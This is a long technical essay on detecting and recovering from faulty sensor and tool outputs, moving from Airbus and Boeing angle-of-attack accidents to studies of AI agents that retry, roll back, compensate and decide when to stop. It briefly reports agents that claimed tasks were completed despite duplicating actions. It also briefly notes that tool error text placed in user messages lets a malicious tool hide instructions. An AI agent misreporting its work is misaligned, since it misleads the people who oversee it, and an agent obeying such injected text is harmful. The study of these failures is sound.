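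The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If it becomes too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose lift. The A320's computers normally keep the pilots from reaching that angle, using three sensors with small vanes that turn in the airflow. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft, probably without masking the sensors properly, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Water entered at least two of the sensors and froze at high altitude.

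The frozen sensors showed 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are normal for cruising. The computers discard a sensor that differs from the other two, so they kept the two wrong values and rejected the correct one. The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test the stall protection, which never engaged. The third sensor still triggered a stall warning at 99 knots, but the crew lost control during the recovery.

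The design assumed that two sensors would not fail in the same way at the same time. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), an Australian report on a Qantas accident, says Airbus already knew from the A320's design that this could happen. For the related A330 and A340, Airbus put the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. It based that estimate on failure analyses from the makers of the air data units, which are a poor guide to how often an external cause, such as water from a hose, will affect two sensors on the same day.

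Another check did detect a problem. In level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight W:

W = ½ρV²S·C(α)

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack α and the position of the flaps. One computer used the angle of attack to estimate the weight, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. If α is frozen and nothing else in the formula changes, the first estimate is proportional to the square of the speed, so an aircraft that slows by 20% seems to lose 36% of its weight.

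This is analytical redundancy, and it worked. According to the official findings quoted by the aviation writer Albright, the gap between the two weights triggered the message "CHECK GW" (gross weight), but the crew did not notice it. Even if they had, they would have had to work out that the sensors were at fault, because the message mentioned only the weight.

### Spikes that passed the filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the Airbus A330's three air data units began sending brief false values marked as valid. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously.

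The other two units worked normally, so a median of the three would have given the right angle of attack. The A330's computers used the median for most quantities, but not for this one. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft, and both can be wrong when it slips sideways through the air. On a test flight in 1991, this had led the computers to reject the correct sensor on the left. Airbus therefore changed the design to use the average of sensors 1 and 2, with further rules to keep out bad values:

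- If either sensor departs too far from the median, the computers reuse the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the departure lasts more than one second, they reject that unit for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, they accept the next readings from sensors 1 and 2 without checking them against the median.

The last rule left a gap. The table follows Airbus's reconstruction of the first dive, as ATSB describes it.

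| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° (average) |

Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit. Another safeguard smoothed out sudden jumps by limiting how fast the value could change, but the computers did not apply this limit to the first reading after the 1.2 seconds. The false 26° therefore entered at once, and the limit then prolonged the error by letting the value fall only gradually. The pilots' controls had no influence on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

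The filter assumed that a reading taken 1.2 seconds after a spike would be correct. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight. The assumption held well for a long time, since this was the only known accident of its kind in over 28 million flight hours. Airbus has since redesigned the filter.

Many of the spikes occurred because the unit's processor labeled the value of one quantity as another. The vane did not cause the spikes. An agent can receive the same kind of error from a database that returns a genuine value under the wrong product code.

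### One sensor in control

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs with MCAS, a function that automatically pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. On the Lion Air flight, one faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* attributes the Ethiopian crash to a similar malfunction.

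MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators named this as one of nine factors contributing to the crash. If MCAS had compared two sensors, a disagreement between them would have been reason enough to switch it off.

The design relied on the pilots to step in. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance that assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer and did not understand what the aircraft was doing. A developer makes a similar assumption by letting an agent act on a single sensor and counting on a human supervisor to catch the errors. To catch them, the supervisor needs enough time and some independent information about the true value.

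### Language models as judges of a robot's perception

In the household robot test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted or rejected the outputs of an object detector and a movement planner. The tasks, such as putting a cooked apple in the sink, came from the ALFRED benchmark. Along with each output, the models received the camera image and the state of the task.

The test covered 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs, and the errors came from the tools themselves. A planned movement counted as wrong if it failed in the simulation. A detector output counted as wrong only if the mistake affected an object that mattered to the task.

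The score, F1, combines two measures. When the aim is to find errors, precision P is the share of rejected outputs that really were wrong, and recall R is the share of wrong outputs that the model rejected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a scale from 0 to 100, the best scores for the planner were 60 for GPT-4o and 65 for Gemini. For the object detector, they were 69 and 67. These scores reflect more skill if errors were rare, because a model that rejected every output would score 67 if half the outputs were wrong but only 33 if a fifth were.

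Both models rejected many detector outputs that were good enough for the task, including outputs with no errors. They noticed errors more easily when there were more of them, but had trouble distinguishing harmful errors from harmless ones.

The models did better where they could use knowledge about objects and events. It was harder to judge whether the robot could move forward than whether it could handle an object, because moving forward depends only on the space ahead. In one case, the robot had alternated between failed attempts to open a microwave and successful steps forward. The model inferred that the robot had probably been standing too far from the microwave.

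These models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. Some errors were also impossible to judge from the image. For example, the simulator sometimes prevented the robot from putting an object on a surface that visibly had room for it.

### Language models on industrial sensor data

*Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on a simulated air-conditioning system. Nine sensors produced hourly readings for ten days, during which the system developed refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters. Because the sensors themselves worked correctly, the study measures how well a model reads sensor data, which is only part of recognising a bad sensor.

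For each hour, the models judged whether anything was abnormal. The researchers compared the models with simple rules that raised an alarm when a sensor left its normal range, varied more than usual or shifted suddenly. The table also includes our calculation for a detector that raises an alarm every hour, assuming 73% of the hours contained a fault.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
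|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Simple rules | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Alarm every hour | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The models nearly matched the rules, but neither did better than an alarm that is always on. The F1 score hides this because faults were so common. This also weakens Lee and colleagues' evidence that summary statistics help. GPT-4.1-nano scored up to 0.84 with summaries and as little as 0.79 with raw readings, but by our calculation it raised false alarms in roughly three-quarters of the normal hours at its lowest score and in nearly all of them at its highest.

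A model can raise a false alarm when it misinterprets the context. In one case, a model flagged an airflow of 1,000 as abnormal and a possible sensor malfunction, although the airflow had reached 1,000 before. Lee and colleagues note that an expert would expect such a value when cooling demand is high.

GPT-4o did better at naming the fault. The prompt described the symptoms of each fault, such as low suction pressure and high compressor power for a refrigerant leak. With a separate prompt for each fault type, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.59. The rules scored zero, largely because they required every symptom of a fault to be pronounced at once. Answering "yes" to every question would score about 0.45, so GPT-4o showed some skill. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.44, no better than always answering "yes".

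In a separate 20-day test with one recurring fault, adding the correct answers from earlier rounds to the prompt did not reliably help. Accuracy fell in the early rounds, and most versions kept reporting faults during a long period without any. GPT-4o with raw readings recovered to 100% accuracy in that period but then missed the final fault.

### Filters for the signal, language models for the context

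These results suggest using numerical filters to monitor the signal and a language model to interpret the alarms. The A330's computers checked the angle of attack 25 times a second, far faster than a large language model can answer. Speed matters less in a warehouse, but a small program can still record the scale's reading every minute with very little computation and apply the same test each time.

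The case for the language model is weaker. In the XL Airways crash, the signs of the fault included a weight warning, two vanes that had not moved for about 40 minutes, and a recent wash. A model with access to the alarms, the sensor history and the maintenance log might have connected them. The inference about the microwave and GPT-4o's results in naming faults suggest some ability to connect such signs, but the false alarm about the airflow shows that a model can also report a sensor fault that does not exist.

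Lee and colleagues propose combining rules with language models, but neither they nor Sun and colleagues tested the two together. When Dubey simulated a similar combination for agent runs, it lost more than half of the language model's detections. Lee and colleagues also leave to future work whether models can distinguish a drifting sensor from a real equipment fault, which an agent in this role would need to do.

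A language model can also do its work before the system starts running. Lee and colleagues describe Argos, in which language model agents write, check and refine human-readable rules for detecting anomalies in cloud computing data. They also describe SigLLM, which has a language model forecast a signal and then compares the forecast with the actual readings. Forecasting worked better than asking the model to point out anomalies directly, though specialised neural networks scored higher.

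If the model reviews alarms during operation, it should not be able to cancel them on its own. If a filter catches 95% of sensor faults and the model wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real alarms, together they catch only 85.5% of faults. In the warehouse, the program could block the scale's readings as soon as they freeze, while the model looks for a cause and suggests what to check. The scale would return to use only after a worker put a known weight on it and the reading changed by the right amount.

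## Recovering after a wrong output has been used

Suppose the agent works out from the ledger and the scale that the API's count of 240 crates is wrong. By then it may have calculated a shortfall of 60 crates on an order for 300, bought 60 crates from a supplier and told the customer to expect a delay. Blocking the API prevents further false counts, but the old count and the shortfall are still in the agent's context and plan, and the supplier is still going to deliver the extra crates.

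This kind of cleanup is usually missing when agent runs fail. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the errors were bad decisions or fabrications by the agents themselves, and the median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the wrong information. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents clean up successfully.

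### Right answers without an acknowledged error

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, starts from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools. They did this in 3,175 runs with three models and six kinds of alteration.

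Agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the runs, or about five in eight recoveries, they did so without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually didn't notice wrong evidence written in fluent prose.

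These rates are much better than those in the search test by Yang and colleagues, where every further search supported the same false answer. Here, the later calls returned correct information, and the models had already answered the same questions correctly.

Silent recovery is enough for a quiz question. In the warehouse, an agent that reads the scale and quietly starts using 418 will answer the next stock question correctly, but the purchase of 60 crates will still stand. To cancel it, the agent has to recognise that the earlier count was wrong and that it based the purchase on that count.

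### Retrying and switching tools

A retry is the cheapest response, but it fails every time if the tool is permanently broken. Let q be the share of faults that are permanent and p the chance that a transient fault also spoils the next call. After n failed retries,

P(permanent) = q / (q + (1 − q)pⁿ)

Suppose a fault is equally likely to be permanent or temporary (q = 50%), and a retry fails 20% of the time when the fault is temporary (p = 20%). One failed retry raises the probability of a permanent fault to 83%, and a second raises it to 96%. The agent should then try another tool. If the fault is silent, so that the tool reports no error, the agent first needs to check another source, such as the ledger, to see that the retry failed.

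Dubey tested automatic retries in 25 live runs with injected faults. The retries fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and none of the others. When the tool itself was broken, retrying returned the same broken result. The program was still useful for ending hopeless runs early, stopping agents stuck in a loop after 10 steps instead of 30.

Random faults make recovery hard to measure, because an agent that always retries looks good whenever the fault happens to clear. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes in advance what each task requires. In some tasks a retry can work, in others one tool stays blocked and the agent has to find an equivalent, and in others every route stays blocked. Other calls also fail at random, with error messages or silently corrupted outputs. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, faults lowered the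 success rate in 69 of 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

The researchers then tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small model. One adds recovery notes to the prompt, with a list of equivalent tools, rules for retrying, and estimates of how often earlier runs recovered from each error. The other trains the model with reinforcement learning on tasks with faults. The table gives the share of 402 retail tasks that the agent completed.

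| Remedy | Tools working | Faults injected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Recovery notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The notes helped more than the training and required no access to the model's weights. However, the program updated its estimates after each task using the benchmark's pass-or-fail result, and a deployed agent often gets no such result.

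The useful part of Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitors also turned out to be a list of alternatives. When an output breaks one of the learned rules, the program leaves the output in place and attaches a notice that lists the violated property and the tools that could provide the information instead. The agent can ignore the notice.

On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four DeepSeek and Qwen models completed 10.9% of their runs without the notices and 28.1% with them. The notices warned of a fault and listed other tools to try. After a notice, the agent switched to a listed tool in 48.6% of cases, called some other tool in 33.5% and retried in 14.0%. In separate tests with the two DeepSeek models, a notice without the list did no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. A generic warning did about as well as a description of the exact violation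 when both included the list, although the tests were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the description. These results suggest that many agents failed because they didn't know what else to try.

How much a notice helps depends on whether the fault stops the task. In simulated shop tasks, notices about an impossible order status raised one model's completed runs from 6 to 20 out of 50. When totals didn't add up, the model completed 35 of 50 runs with or without notices. Completed runs can also contain undetected damage. In a test with faults modelled on real incidents, corrupted values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could track them, and around two-thirds of the affected runs still passed.

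### How the error reaches the model

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) kept the error and the advice the same but changed where they appeared in the conversation. It tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Some errors were temporary, some could be fixed by changing the call, and some were impossible for the agent to overcome, in which case it should stop and tell the user.

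Normally the error appears only in the tool's output. When it did, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the right response. The researchers then had the program write a note with the failed call, its error and one sentence of advice. In one version the note replaced the failed call in the history, and in another it followed the failed call as a new user message.

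Replacing the failed call with a note helped most models retry, but it worked badly for two Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of the impossible errors when it received the ordinary tool output, 100% when the note followed the failed call, and 2% when the note replaced it. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools in all 60 cases even when the replacement note included the instruction "Do not call any tool again." For the other models, replacing the call and adding the note after it worked about equally well on average.

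The version that keeps the failed call raised success on ToolMaze's explicit faults by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient faults, where Qwen3-8B's success rose from 3% to 43%. The program classified each error by its wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of these errors. A comparison program that was told which fault had been injected raised success by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points for the two size groups. On Kraishan's benchmark, the notes made no measurable difference.

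These notes are added only after an error message, so a silent fault won't produce one unless a separate check finds it. They also create a security risk because they put text from a tool in a user message, which models tend to treat as more authoritative. A malicious tool could hide instructions in its error text.

### Withdrawing a value

Once the agent knows that the API is faulty, the program can block further calls to it and tell the model to disregard the count of 240. The number stays in the context, so the model has to reason as if it were absent. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests this on ten open models. In the simplest task, the model picks the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Suppose the model picks candidate B, who has priority, and the user then withdraws the priority. B is still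 the right answer if B also has the highest score.

All ten models answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of cases where it should stay the same. They tended to drop the conclusion along with its first reason. Having the models write out a short reasoning step raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average across four sets of tasks. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and on one set of tasks they did better when the answer should stay the same than when it should change.

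The same mistake could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the agent declined an order because of the false count, but the customer also has unpaid invoices that rule out new orders. When it learns that the count was wrong, the agent might accept the order. It should instead decide again from all the remaining facts.

### Returning to an earlier point

A program can also remove the false value by restoring the context to a point before the value arrived. Dubey did this with 55 failed runs that automatic checks had flagged. The program returned each run to the last step where the agent gathered facts, and the agent continued from there with one of several messages. Each rate is the average of three repeats.

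| Message after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A request to check again | 36% |
| Which check had failed, without values | 45% |
| The finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The first row shows how many failures a fresh attempt fixes by luck. Naming the failed check fixed almost three times as many, and this is the only improvement that remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Supplying values as well did not help further, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs because the checks had not flagged any of them.

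Most of these failures were arithmetic mistakes made with correct tool outputs, so the agent could succeed by reusing those outputs. If an output is false, the agent has to roll back to before the call and then call a source that works.

The agent may also have changed files since then. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save the context c and the working files s together at each step:

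dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt. The program restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both solved more tasks this way than by continuing or by starting over with notes. After each submission, the benchmark showed the agents which requirement they had failed first, which helped them notice that they were stuck.

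AgentRewind restores earlier tool outputs from a log, which avoids repeating the calls and their effects. But if the agent rolls back to a checkpoint made after the wrong output arrived, that output is restored too, so the agent must know which call produced it. A rollback also can't fix a bad plan that the agent would make again. In a study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35.

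### Recomputing what depended on the value

Rolling back discards everything that came after the checkpoint, including correct work. If the program records where each value came from, it can find the affected items and leave the rest alone. For the warehouse, the record might look like this:

| Item | Derived from | Affected by the false count? |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of 240 crates | Inventory API | Yes |
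| Shortfall of 60 crates | Stock, customer's order | Yes |
| Purchase of 60 crates | Shortfall | Yes |
| Email about a delay | Shortfall | Yes |
| Delivery address | Customer database | No |

The program follows the links from the API's count to the shortfall, and from there to the purchase and the email. With the corrected stock of 420, the shortfall is zero, so the purchase was unnecessary and the email is wrong.

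*PACMI* (2026) traces this idea to truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979. These systems store the justification for each belief and withdraw the belief when it loses its support. The search for affected statements is very fast. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a program that had the correct links found all of them, including those affected indirectly, in under a microsecond.

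Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested such records on agents that remember past checks. In one example, a software library passes a security check because the model it uses and the key that signs that model are both valid. Much later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Nothing in the message refers to the library, so the agent's memory still says that it passed. The researchers' program, Tether, applies the rule

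valid(v) = own(v) ∧ valid(u₁) ∧ … ∧ valid(uₙ)

where own(v) means that item v has no fault of its own, and u₁ to uₙ are the items it depends on. If any of these fails, Tether marks the stored result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again before relying on it.

In simulated conversations, agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that a failure elsewhere had made invalid. With Tether, they published 0.3% and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding all stored results after any failure was as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. But the records have to be complete. When users mentioned the dependencies in a different conversation from the check, Tether missed some links, and the agents published 9.4% to 22.1% of the invalid items.

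The program can automatically record which tool call returned 240, but it can't record whether the model used that number to calculate the shortfall. To track that, either the model has to state its sources or the program has to do the calculation itself.

Not every affected item needs correcting. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) points out that this depends on whether correcting the wrong output changes the right answer for that item, and on what the agent has stored. For example, an order for 200 crates needs no correction if the agent can ship it under both the wrong count and the corrected one.

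### Reversing actions outside the agent

Restoring the agent's context and files doesn't cancel the purchase or recall the email. Database engineers handle such cases with a saga, a series of steps, each with a compensating action that undoes its effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this to agents. For a purchase, the compensating action is a cancellation, which works only until the supplier ships the order. An email can't be fully undone. The agent can send a correction, but the customer may already have bought the crates elsewhere. The agent should then report what it did and what it could not undo.

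*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that if several agents act at the same time, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of actions to reverse. Of the 435 works in this survey, only 27 offer any way to roll back.

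A rollback can cause new damage. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that returns to a checkpoint from before a bank transfer and sends the transfer again. The model writes a new reference number the second time, so the bank accepts the repeat as a separate transfer.

### When a confirmation is lost

An agent can also repeat an action when the tool wrongly reports that it failed. If the purchase order for 60 crates times out after the supplier has accepted it, a second order brings the total to 120 crates.

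Reading the supplier's records before retrying, as in the tests by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, usually prevents duplicate actions. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) found situations where it does not. The study ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with simulated billing, email and other services, and counted every completed action. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

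| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the second case, the agent looks for the order, finds nothing and sends it again, and then the first order arrives. Li proves that no amount of checking can prevent this unless the agent knows how long a request can be delayed. An order that never arrives and one that arrives after a delay of δ look the same to the agent until the delayed order appears in the supplier's records. An agent that always resends a lost order within time T will therefore also resend a delayed one if δ is longer than T.

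Being able to look up an action afterwards can make an agent more likely to duplicate it. Among actions that could not safely be repeated, the strongest models duplicated about 30% of those they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator.

An idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, solves the problem in all three cases. When Li let every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried 432 delayed requests with their original keys, and none led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

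Waiting is a good alternative only if delays are short and predictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited up to an hour before checking got 84% of episodes right and took 50 minutes on average. A program that attached keys automatically got 94% right in 1.5 minutes.

The program should therefore create one key for each intended action and store it outside the model's context, where neither a rollback nor a reworded request can change it. It should also keep its own list of what it has sent, because agents don't report this reliably. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

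## When to continue, check again or stop

An agent that doubts a value can use it anyway, check it again or stop. The right choice depends on how likely the value is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In experiments, some agents keep calling a broken tool, and others give up because of a fault that would have cleared within seconds.

### The cost of acting and the cost of stopping

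Suppose the warehouse agent is about to buy crates from a supplier that takes nothing back. If the stock count is wrong, the purchase wastes L = $10,000. If the agent stops until a worker has counted the shelf, the delay costs H = $200, whether the count was right or not. Let p be the probability that the count is wrong. Acting then costs pL on average, so the agent should stop when

pL > H, or p > H/L

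The threshold here is 200/10,000 = 2%. Suppose one count in 50 is wrong, so p is 2% before the agent looks for evidence. Acting and stopping then both cost $200 on average, so even weak evidence can determine which is better.

### How much a warning is worth

A warning raises p by an amount that depends on two rates. If the warning appears for a share d of wrong values and a share f of correct ones, the probability after a warning is

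p′ = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The agent's own suspicion is one possible warning. In Kraishan's experiment, agents reported a problem after 58.8% of silent faults and after 26.8% of calls with nothing wrong. Another possible warning comes from Dubey's check, which tests whether an output has a shape its tool can return. It flagged 46% of runs with corrupted content and none of 1,825 healthy runs. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.16%, at 95% confidence, and the table uses this upper limit.

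| Evidence | Share of wrong values | Share of correct values | Probability that the value is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2% |
| The agent reports a problem | 58.8% | 26.8% | 4.3% |
| The agent reports no problem | 41.2% | 73.2% | 1.1% |
| The shape check raises an alarm | 46% | 0.16% or less | 85% or more |
| The shape check raises no alarm | 54% | 99.84% or more | 1.1% |

An agent's report of a fault is very weak evidence of a real one, because agents also report so many faults that don't exist. An alarm from the shape check is far stronger evidence, although the check catches fewer faults. A lack of warning from the agent is as reassuring as a lack of warning from the check.

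These rates come from different tasks, so they illustrate the method but can't be used to rank the two warnings. Kraishan counted reactions to single tool outputs, while Dubey counted whole runs. Dubey's check would also not flag the false count of 240, because its shape is normal. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one output in 1,000 were wrong, the probability that an output flagged by the shape check was wrong could be as low as about 22%.

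### What another check is worth

Now suppose the agent can pay $5 for a check that detects 90% of wrong counts and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones. It stops if there is an alarm and buys the crates if there isn't. The check raises an alarm in 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of cases and misses a wrong count in 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%. The average cost is

5 + 0.067 × 200 + 0.002 × 10,000 = $38.40

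which is less than a fifth of the cost of acting or stopping at once. The next table applies the same calculation to the two warnings above, treating them as free.

| Strategy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $200 |
| Stop at once | $200 |
| Stop if the agent reports a problem | $137 |
| Stop if the shape check raises an alarm | $110 |
| Pay for the 90% check and stop if it raises an alarm | $38 |

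Even the agent's unreliable report saves money here, because the decision was evenly balanced. A check is worth paying for only if its result can change what the agent does. If the supplier took crates back for a fee, so that a mistaken purchase cost only $500, the threshold would be 200/500 = 40%. The probability of a wrong count after an alarm from the 90% check is 27%, which is below that threshold. The agent should then buy the crates even after an alarm, so it has no reason to run the check.

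### Checking until the evidence is clear

One check may not be enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the general form of the problem during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to test as few items as possible before accepting or rejecting a batch. Wald's sequential probability ratio test multiplies the evidence from each result xₙ:

Λₙ = Λₙ₋₁ × P(xₙ | wrong) / P(xₙ | correct), with Λ₀ = 1

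The agent stops once Λ reaches an upper limit A, uses the value once Λ falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise checks again. If it tolerates a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the limits are approximately

A = (1 − β)/α,  B = β/(1 − α)

For α = 1% and β = 5%, this gives A = 95 and B = 0.051. With the 90% check, an alarm multiplies Λ by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and a result without an alarm multiplies it by 0.1/0.95 = 0.105.

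| Results so far | Λ | Probability that the count is wrong | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.105 | 0.21% | Check again |
| No alarm twice | 0.011 | 0.02% | Use the count |
| Alarm | 18 | 27% | Check again |
| Alarm, then no alarm | 1.9 | 3.7% | Check again |
| Alarm twice | 324 | 87% | Stop |

For the first six checks, the test is simply to act or stop as soon as one kind of result leads the other by two. The agent needs 2.2 checks on average. It stops for 0.3% of correct counts and accepts 1.2% of wrong ones, and the average cost falls from $38 to $18. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

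The calculation assumes that the checks err independently, so the second check should use the ledger and the third should use the scale. CUSUM, the cumulative-sum test for small persistent errors, is a Wald test that restarts whenever the evidence suggests that the source is working, so it suits a source that may fail at any time.

### Rules a program can enforce

A Wald test has no fixed end, and few developers know the exact error rates of their checks. Programs therefore usually enforce simpler rules.

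A retry limit caps the number of attempts at one call. If retries usually fix temporary faults, a limit of two is enough. A cap on the total number of calls is cruder. Kraishan stopped every run after 15 calls. Of the runs without a fault, 23.2% reached this cap, compared with 24.8% to 31.7% of those with one, so reaching it was almost no evidence of a fault.

A circuit breaker protects all later calls to a tool. Like the electrical switch it is named after, it has a closed state, which lets calls through, and an open state, which blocks them. It might open after five failures in a row and block every call for a minute. Then it lets a single test call through, closes again if that call succeeds, and stays open otherwise.

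An ordinary circuit breaker counts error messages, so a silent fault never opens it. For the warehouse, it would also have to count failed comparisons with the ledger. A query with a known answer is a better test call than one that only checks for errors, because the faulty API returns 240 without an error and would close the breaker at once. Under a related rule, Dubey's program escalates an output with an impossible shape instead of asking the agent to repair it.

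A system falls back to its safe default state when nobody makes a decision. Railway engineers, for example, design signals to turn red when the signals lose power. In the warehouse, the program can mark each purchase as "on hold" before the agent starts checking and release it only after the checks pass. If the agent crashes or runs out of calls, the purchase stays on hold and nothing goes to the supplier.

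The threshold should also be stricter for actions the agent cannot undo. In the next table, stopping always costs $200 and only the action changes.

| Action based on the count | Loss if the count is wrong | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a restocking plan for a manager to review | $250 | 80% |
| Order crates that the supplier takes back for a fee | $500 | 40% |
| Order crates that the supplier won't take back | $10,000 | 2% |
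| Sign a year's supply contract | $100,000 | 0.2% |

An agent can therefore keep drafting the plan with a count that is too uncertain to base a purchase on. This requires identifying which of its actions cannot be undone, and a developer can list these in advance.

The last rule is to hand the decision to a person. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two controls on dots, the company's always-on agents. Users define what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts.

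People can review only a limited number of cases. Out of 1,000 counts, a single 90% check would send a worker 67, of which only 18 would be wrong. A worker who sees mostly false alarms may start approving purchases without looking at the shelf. The sequential test would send the worker about 22 counts, of which about 20 would be wrong.

### When stopping is dangerous

So far, stopping has cost much less than a wrong action. Suppose the agent also controls a cold store and suspects that the temperature sensor has frozen. Shutting down would spoil $15,000 worth of food, while acting on a wrong reading would spoil $10,000 worth, so H/L is 1.5. Since p cannot exceed 1, the agent should never simply stop, however sure it is that the sensor is wrong.

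The agent may also be able to run the cooling without the sensor, at a fixed setting that keeps the food safe in any weather, and call a worker. This wastes some electricity but avoids both large losses. Similarly, a pilot who distrusts an airspeed reading can't stop in mid-air, so they fly at a known pitch and engine power. Developers need to work out such fallbacks beforehand, because an agent that has just lost its only sensor would have trouble devising one.

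Stopping can also do more harm at some points in a task than at others. If the agent stops after cancelling an order with one supplier but before placing it with another, the warehouse gets no delivery. It should check the count before cancelling. If it only begins to doubt the count after cancelling, restoring the first order may be better than stopping.

A halt also does more harm if nobody notices it. An agent that stops on Friday evening may delay an order until Monday. If 50 agents rely on the same check, one faulty update to it can stop them all at once, even though each is following a sensible rule.

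### Agents that keep going

Kraishan recorded how often agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault.

| Fault | Same tool three or more times in a row | Same tool with identical inputs | Run ended at the 15-call cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not measured | Not measured | 23.2% |
| Timeout | 21.4% | 1.1% | 24.8% |
| Missing tool | 12.5% | 1.1% | 29.3% |
| Renamed parameter | 17.6% | 1.8% | 31.7% |
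| Silently corrupted value | 22.2% | 0.8% | 25.9% |

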